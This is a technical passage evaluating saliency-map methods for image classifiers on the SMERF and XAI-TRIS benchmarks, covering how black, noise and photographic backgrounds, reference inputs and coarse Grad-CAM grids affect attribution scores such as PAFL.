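Kim and colleagues also compare the mean attribution on the relevant objects with the mean on the irrelevant ones, which leaves out the background. This comparison can reveal an error that PAFL doesn't. If an image under the large-box rule contains both boxes, and a map gives every pixel of both the same value, PAFL is 100/116 = 0.86. The score is high only because the large box has more pixels. The two means are equal, which shows that the map doesn't distinguish between the boxes. In Kim and colleagues' results, the relevant object had the higher mean in every bucket for the large-box rule. For the letter rule, some methods occasionally gave the irrelevant boxes a slightly higher mean.

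### Scores without a model

To interpret a score, we need to know what a map made without the model would get. A map that gives every pixel the same value has a PAFL equal to the object's share of the image area, which is the chance level. A map of random positive values has about the same PAFL on average. The next table gives approximate values, calculated from the formulas, for the large box alone in a TextBox image.

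| Score | Random map | Perfect map |
|---|---|---|
| PAFL | 0.02 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.02 | 1 |
| IOU | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relative importance | 1 | 41 |
| EMD score | 0.54 (box in a corner) to 0.77 (box in the centre) | 1 |

An EMD score of 0.75 may therefore be no better than chance, while a PAFL of 0.2 is about eight times the chance level.

Random maps are easy to beat because they depend on neither the image nor the model. *XAI-TRIS* adds three controls that use the image but not the model. Two are filters that respond to edges. The Sobel filter measures how quickly brightness changes horizontally and vertically, and the Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides. The third control is the raw image, used directly as a map. Kim and colleagues include a random map and an edge filter, but not the raw image.

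On a black background, the raw image is the hardest of these to beat. When the image contains only the large box, the box's pixels are 1 and all others are 0. Under the large-box rule, the image is therefore its own correct map, and its PAFL is 1. With both boxes present, its PAFL is still 0.86. A saliency method can pass the 0.5 threshold in these buckets without revealing anything about the network.

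In its common form, the Laplace filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours' values. Wherever a white pixel touches a black one, this adds one unit to the absolute output on each side of the border. For a single white shape on black, exactly half of the absolute output therefore falls inside the shape, so PAFL is 0.5, which is Kim and colleagues' threshold. If the correct region included a one-pixel margin around the shape, PAFL would be 1. These controls matter because the Laplace filter beat nearly all the saliency methods in some *XAI-TRIS* tasks.

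The controls have to be rerun on every background. If the large box lies on a photograph whose average brightness is a third of white, the raw image puts 100 units on the box and 1,332 on the background, so its PAFL drops from 1 to 0.07 even though no network is involved. A saliency method whose PAFL falls from 0.8 to 0.3 on the same photograph has become worse in absolute terms, but it has gone from below this control to well above it.

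Reversing the colour coding can also separate the effect of brightness from that of edges. Clark and colleagues did this in one experiment, making the highest number stand for the darkest colour. The pictures contain the same information and the absolute output of the Laplace filter doesn't change, but the raw-image control now gives dark areas the highest scores. If a method's maps also switch to dark areas, they probably depend on the stored pixel values, whereas edges are a more likely explanation if the maps stay the same.

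### One threshold for objects of different sizes

A PAFL above 0.5 means that more than half the attribution is on the relevant objects. How hard that is to achieve depends on the objects' size. The table assumes a single object with an attribution of 1 per pixel and an even background.

| Object | Share of the image (chance level) | Background level at which PAFL is 0.5 | Relative importance at that point |
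|---|---|---|---|
| Small box, 16 pixels | 0.4% | 0.4% of the object's level | 128 |
| Large box, 100 pixels | 2.4% | 2.5% | 20 |
| Object A, 247 pixels | 6.0% | 6.4% | 8.3 |
| Object filling half the image | 50% | 100% | 1 |

A background at only 0.4% of the small box's attribution level lowers PAFL to 0.5, even though it is too faint to see on a heatmap. When the object fills half the image, a completely even map reaches the 0.5 threshold.

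Objects this large are normal in standard photo collections. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that an even map puts 54.7% of its attribution inside the bounding box on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 32.2% on PASCAL VOC. For objects that fill at most a quarter of the image, the figures are 12.8% and 10.0%. The simplest form of LRP put 63.2% inside the box on ImageNet and 48.0% on PASCAL VOC, so it would pass the 0.5 threshold on ImageNet and fail on PASCAL VOC. Relative importance reverses the order, with 1.35 on ImageNet and 2.13 on PASCAL VOC, so the threshold would have hidden the weaker result on ImageNet. The two collections were tested with different networks, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues blame the weaker result on the deeper network used for ImageNet.

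Object size also affects relative importance, whose highest possible value is 1 divided by the object's share of the image. This maximum is 256 for the small box and 2 for an object that fills half the image, so small objects can dominate an average. The safest practice is to report PAFL next to the chance level for the same objects and to compare backgrounds only with object sizes held fixed.

### Averages and the worst bucket

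An average over buckets can hide a consistent error. For the two simple rules, most methods that Kim and colleagues tested had an average PAFL above 0.5. But as more objects appeared in the image, PAFL fell and SAFL rose, even though the rule stayed the same. IOU showed hardly any difference. Only one method, a version of DeepLIFT, passed in every bucket with both relevant and irrelevant objects for both simple rules.

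The differences were larger for the complex rules. Under Complex-CR2, where the large box decides whether the small box or the letter matters, most methods passed in a bucket that had the small box but not the large one. In buckets with the large box, with or without the small box, all of them clearly failed. For 13 of 15 methods, the lowest PAFL came from the bucket with the large box and a B, where the correct map marks only the box and most methods put more attribution on the letter. The network had classified every test image in that bucket correctly, so misclassification doesn't explain the result. The average alone would not show a user that the maps point to the wrong object in one particular kind of image.

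The worst bucket's score shouldn't replace the average, however. According to the published lists, 14 buckets have something to mark under the two simple rules and 37 under the five complex ones. The lowest of 37 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 14 even if the methods do equally well on both sets of rules, so the count alone may explain some of the gap between the worst scores. Comparing backgrounds avoids this problem if the rules and buckets stay the same. Naming the worst bucket for each background still helps, because equally low scores can come from different combinations of objects.

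## What happens when black is replaced by noise or photographs

The easiest setting for saliency methods is a black background with a rule that depends on one object. Kim and colleagues tested 15 versions in this setting, and all but four had an average PAFL above 0.5 over the buckets. The exceptions were Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation that blocks negative signals on the backward pass but ignores whether a unit was active. None of the four multiplies its result by the pixel's value, a step that would make the result zero at every black pixel.

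Adding irrelevant objects lowered PAFL for all 15 versions. A letter lowered it under the large-box rule, and a large box lowered it under the letter rule, because some of the attribution moved to the new object.

Rescale was the version of DeepLIFT that passed everywhere under both simple rules, in five buckets for the large box and six for the letter. LRP with the ε rule also did well on the large box, with a PAFL above 0.5 even in its worst bucket.

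### Several relevant objects on black

Average PAFL fell for every method when the rule involved several objects. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT stayed just above 0.5, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Every method's average IOU was below 0.5. SAFL rose, and some methods gave the irrelevant objects about as much attribution as the relevant ones.

LRP with the ε rule was the only method that passed, for any of the five complex rules, in every bucket with both relevant and irrelevant objects. It did so only on the networks that detect both boxes. That complex rule has just two such buckets, 11 and 12, because no others contain both boxes and a letter, while the other four complex rules have between four and six each. PAFL also adds up the attribution on the two boxes, so a map that marked only the large box would pass too. We can conclude that LRP put most of its attribution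 on the boxes, but not that a user could see that both of them mattered.

Networks with different rules produce similar maps, which is a problem for users. Kim and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in their tests, on the same four images with all seven networks. Every map highlighted nearly every object. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for the network that uses only the letter. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues show the maps of four networks for one image, two of which rely exclusively on the letter, and ask the audience whether any of them does.

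A larger network doesn't remove the problem. AlexNet and VGG16 showed the same trends on black backgrounds, although DeepLIFT is missing from that comparison because its software didn't support one of their layers. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small changes designed to cause errors, helped somewhat by raising the scores of the Gradient and SmoothGrad for the simple rules, but all methods still did worse on the complex ones.

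### Random pixels

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with noise. They gave each background pixel random red, green and blue values between 0 and 150, out of a maximum of 255. The brightest possible noise is 59% as bright as white, so the objects were still the brightest things in the image. New networks trained on these images reached near-perfect accuracy for all seven rules.

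The noise lowered PAFL in the worst bucket throughout, including for the simple rules. Complex rules again had lower PAFL and higher SAFL than simple ones. The paper reports these results only in charts, so readers have to estimate the size of the drop by eye.

Noise also lowers the scores of the model-free controls. The table gives approximate PAFL values for an image with only the large box, calculated here from the formulas.

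| Map made without the model | Black background | Random pixels from 0 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Raw image | 1 | 0.08 |
| Laplace filter, absolute values | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The Laplace filter's score falls from the threshold for success to below chance, because neighbouring pixels in this kind of noise nearly always differ. Some saliency methods may therefore have improved relative to the controls even though their own scores fell, but the published summary of the noise results compares only the methods' scores.

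### Baseball stadiums

For a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues put the same white objects on photographs of baseball stadiums from Places, a large dataset of scene images. They chose stadiums to stay close to the example of the bat, the hitter and the glove. They trained the networks again and repeated the tests for all seven rules.

With natural backgrounds, PAFL in the worst bucket dropped further than with noise. All methods scored far below 0.5 there, even on simple rules. They still did worse on complex rules than on simple ones. The slides group noise, natural backgrounds and extra irrelevant objects as changes that make the test more realistic and lower performance.

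One possible explanation is that the networks themselves were less accurate. The next table compares their accuracy on the two backgrounds. The figures for black are averages of the published accuracies for each bucket.

| Rule | Black | Stadium photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR (large box) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simple-NR (letter) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Complex-FR (both boxes) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Complex-CR1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
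| Complex-CR2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Complex-CR3 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Complex-CR4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Five of the seven networks were about as accurate on photographs as on black. The lower accuracy of the other two matters more than a figure of 0.93 suggests, because the main comparison uses the worst bucket. If the test for the both-boxes rule again had 500 images in each of 12 buckets, an accuracy of 0.93 means about 420 mistakes. If all of them fell in one bucket, the network would be wrong on 84% of the images there, and the correct map for that bucket would be meaningless. Kim and colleagues published accuracies by bucket only for black, so readers can't check from the paper how the mistakes were distributed.

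The same calculation makes the result for the simple rules more convincing. At an accuracy of 0.99, the large-box network made about 60 mistakes, which could make up at most 12% of any one bucket. Wrong answers therefore can't explain why every method fell so far below 0.5. Even at that accuracy, though, the photograph could affect the network's score without making its answer wrong.

The worst bucket may also differ between backgrounds, so the drop isn't necessarily the effect of the background on any one kind of image. Kim and colleagues also plotted the averages for photographs, but their summary of the experiment and the claim that all methods are far from the threshold are based on the minimum.

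The paper reports PAFL and SAFL for noise and photographs but not IOU, so we can't tell whether the low scores come from weak saliency spread over the stadium or from patches with higher saliency than the object.

Finally, all the photographs show stadiums, which have crowds, floodlights and white lines, some of which may be as bright as the objects and about as small. A clear sky or a lawn could well harm the explanations less. The experiment cannot separate the effect of brightness from that of fine detail, because a stadium photograph differs from black in both.

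### Tetris shapes on three backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* compares backgrounds more broadly. Clark, Wilming and Haufe tested 16 methods on images with T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-square pieces from the game Tetris. They set four tasks:

- **Linear:** the shapes have fixed positions, and the image is a sum of shape and background.
- **Multiplicative:** the positions are also fixed, but the shape changes the background by multiplication.
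- **Moving:** the network has to recognise a T or an L that can appear anywhere and in different rotations.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes in fixed positions, and the label depends on whether they change the background in the same direction or in opposite directions.

The XOR task is the closest to SMERF's complex rules, because neither shape is enough to determine the label.

Each task comes with three backgrounds. White noise gives every pixel an independent random value. Smoothed noise is white noise blurred with a Gaussian filter, which turns the speckle into soft blotches. The third background is photographs from ImageNet. None of the backgrounds is black, so the study shows whether the kind of clutter matters, but not what happens when black is replaced.

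Each dataset has 40,000 images, with 90% for training and 5% each for validation and testing. Clark and colleagues used three kinds of model: logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels; a network with four fully connected layers; and a convolutional network. Logistic regression can solve only the linear task. They trained each model five times and scored maps only for test images that all the suitable models had classified correctly.

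The correct map consists of the shapes' pixels. Unlike SMERF, the benchmark has no buckets for checking whether a network uses all of them. Clark and colleagues accept that a network might use only some of a shape's pixels and be equally correct. They use PAFL partly because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving pixels out.

### Scores that depend on the task and the network

In most cases, replacing white noise with smoothed noise lowered the scores and made them vary more. This was clearest in the PAFL results for the moving shapes. On smoothed noise, the maps for logistic regression and the fully connected network often had a halo of attribution around the shape. Clark and colleagues suspect that the models use these nearby pixels to cancel noise inside the shape.

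In many combinations of task, model and background, PAFL was at or below 0.5 for all methods. LIME failed in every combination. Methods of the same family mostly had similar scores, and DeepSHAP had no consistent advantage over Gradient SHAP, which combines derivatives at randomly sampled points between the image and a reference.

Two related methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, estimate from the data which part of each unit's input is signal and which is noise. They recovered the shapes best in the linear task, as expected from earlier work by the same group. This advantage largely disappeared in the other tasks, except XOR, where both shapes are in the same place in every image. Both methods did worse when the shapes moved than when they were fixed.

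On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the saliency methods for the moving shapes and for XOR. But smoothing also makes the filter a much stronger control, because it removes most of the sharp differences between neighbouring background pixels and leaves the outline of the shape. The filter's lead therefore doesn't by itself measure how much worse the saliency methods had become.

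Surprisingly, the saliency methods did well on the convolutional network for the moving shapes even with ImageNet photographs as backgrounds. LRP had an average PAFL above 0.8 on both white noise and photographs. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP also exceeded 0.8 on white noise, but Clark and colleagues don't list them among the methods above 0.8 for photographs, and they list none for smoothed noise. LRP, at least, seems to have found varied photographs easier than smoothed noise.

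The choice of network also made a large difference. Maps for the fully connected network tended to be noisier than those for the convolutional one, especially on photographs, where they often marked structures in the background. On smoothed noise with moving shapes, the two networks had almost the same accuracy (99.5% and 100%), but a few methods had clearly higher PAFL on the convolutional one.

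### A different signal strength for each background

Clark and colleagues point out that the shapes are stronger on some backgrounds than on others, which weakens these comparisons. A number between 0 and 1, called α, sets how strongly the shape stands out from the background. They chose α separately for each task and background, trying 20 values to find one that gave the models an average accuracy of about 80% or more. The table gives α, with the accuracy of the convolutional network in brackets.

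| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (90.1%) | 0.02 (99.9%) | 0.1 (93.9%) |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 (100%) | 0.04 (98.5%) | 0.3 (91.3%) |
| Moving | 0.575 (100%) | 0.375 (100%) | 0.6 (99.9%) |
| XOR | 0.1 (100%) | 0.1 (100%) | 0.2 (100%) |

In the linear task, α, which sets the strength of the shape, is five times as high for photographs as for smoothed noise and more than three times as high as for white noise. This difference in strength may explain why a method scores better on photographs or worse on smoothed noise. It may also explain the clearest drop in the study, for moving shapes on smoothed noise, because α fell there from 0.575 to 0.375.

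The good result for photographs has a similar problem, because at 0.6 the moving shapes are stronger on photographs than on either kind of noise. Clark and colleagues advise treating the results for this task cautiously, since objects in real images usually stand out much less.

Two comparisons in the table are nearly free of the confound. In the XOR task, white and smoothed noise have the same α, and both networks classified images with either background almost perfectly. Clark and colleagues say the drop from white to smoothed noise holds "in most cases" but don't single out XOR, so the written results don't show whether it holds there.

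The other fair comparison is between white noise and photographs for the moving shapes, with signal strengths of 0.575 and 0.6. LRP scored above 0.8 on both backgrounds. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP scored above 0.8 only on white noise, although the shapes were slightly stronger on photographs. This suggests that photographs are harder for some methods but not others, even when the signal is about equal. The comparison covers only one task and one network design, and the list includes only scores above 0.8, so it doesn't show how far below that the other two methods fell on photographs.

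Using the same α everywhere would only partly solve the problem. The networks would then differ more in accuracy, which Clark and colleagues note also affects the quality of the maps. A background can make classification easier but the maps worse. In the linear task, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy on smoothed noise with α at 0.02, but only 89.7% on white noise with α at 0.03. Smoothed noise was easier to classify despite the weaker shape, yet its maps were mostly worse.

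### In what sense the methods break

Saliency methods fail on photographs if we require them to put most of their attribution on the right object in every kind of image. In SMERF, they all fell far short of this standard on stadium backgrounds, even though the network was 99% accurate and relied on one white object. Several of the same methods had averaged above 0.5 on black backgrounds, and a few had passed in every bucket of at least one simple rule. A method that passes on black may therefore still fail when the same objects appear on a photograph.

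Neither study shows that the maps became worthless, because a PAFL far below 0.5 can still be many times the chance level for small objects. LRP also averaged more than 0.8 on ImageNet photographs, so saliency methods don't always fail on photographs. This is consistent with the stadium experiment, because the LRP average is for images with one strong shape and no competing object, while the stadium figures are for the worst bucket, which is often one with irrelevant objects.

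In both studies, independent random pixels did less damage than some backgrounds with more structure. Stadium photographs were worse than random pixels in SMERF, and smoothed noise was mostly worse than white noise in *XAI-TRIS*. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in both of the harder backgrounds, which might explain the difference. But the stadiums also differed from the noise in brightness, and the smoothed noise often came with weaker shapes, so this explanation still needs testing.

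Both research groups also trained new networks for each background. When the scores fell, both the images and the network had changed, and the new network may have learned to use some of the background.

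## How the saliency method itself puts attribution on the background

A saliency map can highlight the background even when the network ignores it completely. When the background is black, several methods give it a score of exactly zero, even if the network relies on it. Both outcomes can result from how a method computes its scores.

### Why a black pixel gets nothing

Input times Gradient multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value, so a black pixel gets zero attribution however large its derivative is. Integrated Gradients also gives a black pixel zero attribution if the reference input x′ is black, because the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero.

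In the first layer of a network, the signal from pixel i to unit j is wⱼᵢxᵢ, where wⱼᵢ is a weight. A black pixel (xᵢ = 0) sends no signal, so it gets no attribution under LRP's ε rule or its αβ rule, which handles positive and negative signals separately. Some other LRP rules can give attribution to black pixels because in the first layer they use only the weights, or the range of values a pixel could have. DeepLIFT instead uses wⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero wherever the pixel matches its reference value x′ᵢ. LIME behaves similarly if it switches patches off by painting them black, since this leaves black patches unchanged.

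The table shows the attribution of one pixel when its value is 0 and when it is 0.4. In both cases, the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the pixel's brightness.

| Method | Pixel at 0 | Pixel at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input times Gradient | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference of 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, white reference | −0.5 | −0.3 |

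The effect on a whole image is large. Suppose a TextBox image has only the large box, and the derivative is 1 at each of the box's 100 pixels and 0.1 at each of the 3,996 background pixels. The Gradient has a PAFL of 0.20 whatever the background's brightness. Input times Gradient has a PAFL of 1 on a black background, but only 0.38 if every background pixel has the value 0.4. The derivatives are the same in both images, so the drop comes entirely from multiplying by the input.

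On a black background, Input times Gradient would get a PAFL of 1 even with random derivatives, just as the raw image does, because the product is zero everywhere outside the box.

### How well this fits the results on black

Kim and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, so their black background is exactly zero, and multiplying attributions by the input removes any that fall on it. This fits the weak scores of Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet, which do not multiply by the input.

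Gradient and Input times Gradient are the clearest comparison because both use the same derivatives. Inside a white object, where every pixel value is 1, the two maps are identical. Input times Gradient therefore does better on black backgrounds only because it sets the attribution there to zero.

The explanation for the other methods is an inference. *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the software library that Kim and colleagues adapted for most of their methods. It sorts saliency methods into groups called "function", "signal" and "attribution". The four weak methods belong to the first two groups, while Input times Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT are in the attribution group. Neither team connects this grouping with the scores on black backgrounds. Kim and colleagues wrote only that they expected a plain background to help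 the methods.

Input times Gradient and LRP with the ε rule always give black pixels zero attribution, but for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT this depends on using a black reference input. The SMERF paper doesn't state which reference input it used for those two methods, and refers readers to the source code for such settings.

DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM also passed on average under the simple rules, though less convincingly than Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP can give attribution to a black pixel if one of its references has a white object there, because the difference between the test image and that reference isn't zero. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by pixel values, so a method can do reasonably well on black backgrounds without this advantage.

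### Choosing the reference input

According to *Integrated Gradients*, a manual page for the Xplique software library, a reference of zero represents the complete absence of features. That makes sense for white objects on black but not for dark objects. Suppose a classifier detects a black mark at a single pixel with the score S = 1 − x, where x is 0 for black and 1 for white. If the pixel is black, the image and a black reference both score 1, so the pixel gets zero attribution even though the score depends only on that pixel. With a white reference, which scores 0, the pixel gets an attribution of 1.

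With a white reference in TextBox, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would assign zero attribution to every white object, and PAFL would be 0 under every rule. A mid-grey reference treats both colours alike, because white differs from it by 0.5 and black by −0.5.

Preprocessing can unintentionally change which brightness has the value zero. Many programs subtract the average brightness of the training images from each picture before passing it to the network. If the average is 0.4, a pixel of that brightness becomes 0 and gets no attribution from Input times Gradient, while a black pixel becomes −0.4 and can receive attribution. A benchmark should therefore report the network's input values as well as the colours in the picture.

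A test with pasted objects could also use the photograph without the objects as the reference. Every background pixel would then match the reference, so Integrated Gradients would put all its attribution on the objects, whether the background is a stadium or plain black. The map would correctly show which of the added objects changed the score, but it would hide any use the network makes of the stadium. Ordinary photographs also have no matching picture without the object to use as the reference.

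### Derivatives that fluctuate where nothing matters

Without the multiplication, attribution on the background is small only if the derivatives there are small, and they often aren't. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its derivative jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Training adjusts the network to give the right score for each image but doesn't directly control how steeply the score changes around that image. The score can therefore be almost flat overall but have many small, steep ripples. Researchers call the resulting erratic derivatives gradient shattering.

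A formula for the image with only the large box shows how misleading this can be:

S = (sum of xᵢ over the box) + 0.01 · (sum of sin(100xᵢ) over the background)

Changing one background pixel from black to any other value changes the score by at most 0.01, whereas changing one box pixel to black lowers it by 1. But the derivative at a background pixel is cos(100xᵢ), which is 1 when the pixel is black, the same as the derivative at a box pixel. The Gradient map therefore gives every pixel the same attribution, and its PAFL is 0.02.

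In SmoothGrad, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 moves each background pixel across several ripples, so the positive and negative derivatives mostly cancel. With 50 noisy copies, an average of about 0.08 per background pixel remains, and PAFL rises to 0.24. Reaching 0.5 would take about 500 copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but these small remainders still add up in a score summed over thousands of pixels.

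Integrated Gradients also averages over the ripples along the path from the reference to the image. If all background pixels have the value 0.4, it assigns each of them about 0.007, which is exactly what that pixel adds to the score. Its PAFL is 0.77, compared with 0.09 for Input times Gradient, which uses only the derivative at the end of the path. Real networks are more complicated, because pixels interact and the ripples along the path may not cancel.

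Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add noise to the network instead of the image. If E(x, W) is the map for image x and weights W, the two averages are

SmoothGrad: (1/N) · Σₙ E(x + ξₙ, W)

NoiseGrad: (1/M) · Σₘ E(x, W · ηₘ)

where ξₙ is random noise and each ηₘ multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1. They recommend increasing the noise until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy above chance.

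Bykov and colleagues write that it isn't well understood why SmoothGrad works. The noise people normally use is strong enough to push many images across the boundary between two classes, and the network's accuracy falls significantly. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting derivatives near this boundary, where the score is steepest. If so, its map partly describes noisy images that the network would classify differently from the user's original image.

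SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad were tested on handwritten digits placed on small photographs. Each digit class had the same mix of photographs, so the background gave no information about the digit. Localization, measured as the precision of the top-ranked pixels, was 0.73 for the plain Gradient, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for the two combined. But the averaged maps were less concentrated, with concentration scores of 0.53 for SmoothGrad and 0.58 for NoiseGrad, compared with 0.63 for the plain Gradient. Averaging ranked the digit's pixels higher but spread the attribution more evenly, so PAFL may have improved much less than precision.

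Averaging the saliency maps of noisy copies of an image can remove only the attribution that varies between copies. If the network responds to the same fence or floodlight in every copy, the averaged map will still highlight it.

Noise may distort evaluations of saliency methods as well as the maps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether maps change when random numbers replace a network's learned weights. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) warns that noise from gradient shattering may affect how this check ranks saliency methods, and averages maps over altered copies of the image before comparing them. A 2026 experiment points to another influence, which averaging over noisy copies wouldn't remove.

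### A watermark that the network may or may not use

Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a light, translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so the watermark helped predict the class. In another, they put it on half of each class, so it was uninformative. A third version had no watermarks. They used five random splits of the data and trained five networks for each.

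The next table shows how well the networks did on each kind of test data, measured as the percent chance that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Guessing would give 50.

| Watermark in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

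The networks in the first row lost 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the answer, so they had used it as a shortcut. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three kinds of data. A map that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more attribution for networks in the first row than for those in the second.

To test this, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test photograph, with and without the watermark, and computed the relative importance of the pixels the watermark covers. In the copies without it, this was between 1.0 and 1.2. The table gives the results with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the scores each factor explains (R², in per cent), for the networks trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark.

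| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative | None in training | Explained by presence in the image | Explained by role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (DeConvNet) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 68 | 2 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 70 | 3 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 67 | 3 |
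| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39 | 0 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51 | 0 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. Both model-free controls highlighted it too. Moving the watermark to a random position in each image gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the main cause of attribution is salience, meaning how much a structure stands out through its brightness or edges.

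A user who sees a bright watermark in the map of a single network can't tell whether the network uses it to recognise dogs. The difference between 1.8 and 1.7 is far too small to notice, and the user normally has no second network to compare with.

The maps still depend partly on the network. With the αβ rule, the presence of the watermark raises its score from 1.0 to 2.0, and about a third of that rise occurs because the watermark was informative in training. For the other methods, the share is about a quarter. R² makes this effect look smaller because it depends on squared differences and because it pools images with and without the watermark, and training makes little difference for those without it.

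The training data mattered more when Clark and colleagues included the networks that had never seen a watermark. It then explained between 8% and 31% of the variation, while the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67%. These networks gave the watermark the most attribution of all, possibly because an unfamiliar pattern can affect a network's output. Their result fell from 89.8 without watermarks to 84.7 when most dogs and few cats had one, which suggests that the watermark pushed the score towards "cat". A map that highlights the watermark may therefore be faithful, even though the network never learned anything about watermarks.

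The uninformative watermark is stronger evidence against the methods, because it hardly affected how well those networks performed. But a network might still use the watermark's pixels to correct for the brightening of the picture underneath.

Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before scoring the maps. In a network with the shortcut, the watermark should get positive attributions for "dog", while in a network without the shortcut, its positive and negative attributions might be similar in size. Taking absolute values removes this difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether signed maps would have revealed the shortcut.

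They tested only one network design, with the default settings of each method. They didn't control which parts of the animals the networks used, and they acknowledge that the cats and dogs may have received at least as much attribution as the watermark. The results show that attribution on a prominent object is weak evidence that the network learned to rely on it, but they don't show how often the most prominent object receives the most attribution.

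### Reversing the brightness scale

The watermark brightens the picture and adds edges. To find out which mattered more, Clark and colleagues trained new networks with the brightness scale reversed, so that white was 0 and black was 1, and found that accuracy hardly changed.

Attribution changed a great deal. Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε rule now gave the watermark area less attribution with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks but showed no visible shift for the others. This is expected because these three methods multiply by the pixel's value, and a lighter pixel now has a smaller value.

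Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, but it still gave the watermark more attribution on the reversed scale, much as the Laplace filter did. The αβ rule of LRP also kept highlighting the watermark, even though its first step uses products of pixel values and weights. The multiplication therefore explains four of the five results. The αβ rule seems to follow edges more than brightness, but Clark and colleagues don't explain why the two LRP rules behave in opposite ways.

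Their second study changed the lightness of whole images. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on this set relied heavily on lightness, scoring 96.8 on similar data but only 64.3 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

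Clark and colleagues then measured how much attribution went to the lightness numbers. With every method except Deconvolution, brightening a test image raised this amount and darkening it lowered it, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. Deconvolution, again the exception, is the only one of the methods that doesn't multiply by the input. It was also the only one whose response depended on training in a sensible way. It gave lightness slightly more attribution in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness.

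On a photograph, a method that multiplies the network's derivatives by brightness therefore tends to favour a white sign or a bright sky over a dark lawn, even if the derivatives are equally large on all three. The same bias helps these methods when the relevant objects are white and everything else is black. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks may overrate saliency methods if the correct regions stand out visually, and call for tests in which those regions blend into the background.

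### Spill from a coarse grid

Grad-CAM has a different problem, low resolution. Kim and colleagues' networks for the simple rules have three convolutional layers, and each halves the width and height of the image. If the layers pad the edges, a 64 by 64 image becomes an 8 by 8 grid in which each cell represents 64 pixels. Without padding, the grid is even coarser.

Suppose Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which is the usual choice, and highlights equally all the cells that contain part of the large box. The box is 10 pixels wide and each cell is 8, so the box always touches at least four cells, or 256 pixels. PAFL is then at most 100/256 = 0.39, even though the map highlights the right object. PAFL can be higher if Grad-CAM gives more weight to cells that lie mostly inside the box, but that depends partly on where the box falls on the grid.

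The networks for the complex rules have a fourth layer of this kind, which leaves a 4 by 4 grid with 256 pixels per cell. If the small box lies within one cell and only that cell receives attribution, 6% of the attribution falls on the box. Under the both-boxes rule, PAFL is highest when both boxes fit into the same cell. It is then 116/256 = 0.45, so a Grad-CAM map enlarged in plain blocks could never pass the 0.5 threshold.

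When Kim and colleagues moved from simple to complex rules, Grad-CAM's scores fell more than those of Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. Its grid had also become coarser, which may explain part of what looks like a weakness in complex reasoning. The coarser grid can't be the only cause, because scores also fell for complex rules on AlexNet and VGG16.

Grad-CAM can also cause spill because it gives each feature map a single weight. If a filter responds to bright vertical edges and helps the network detect the large box, its feature map is active wherever such edges appear, including on an irrelevant letter. On a plain black background, the filter's response is constant except near the objects and the image border. On a stadium photograph, it can also respond to floodlight poles and white lines, and Grad-CAM adds those responses to the saliency map with the same weight, even if later layers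 don't use them.

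## When the model itself uses the background

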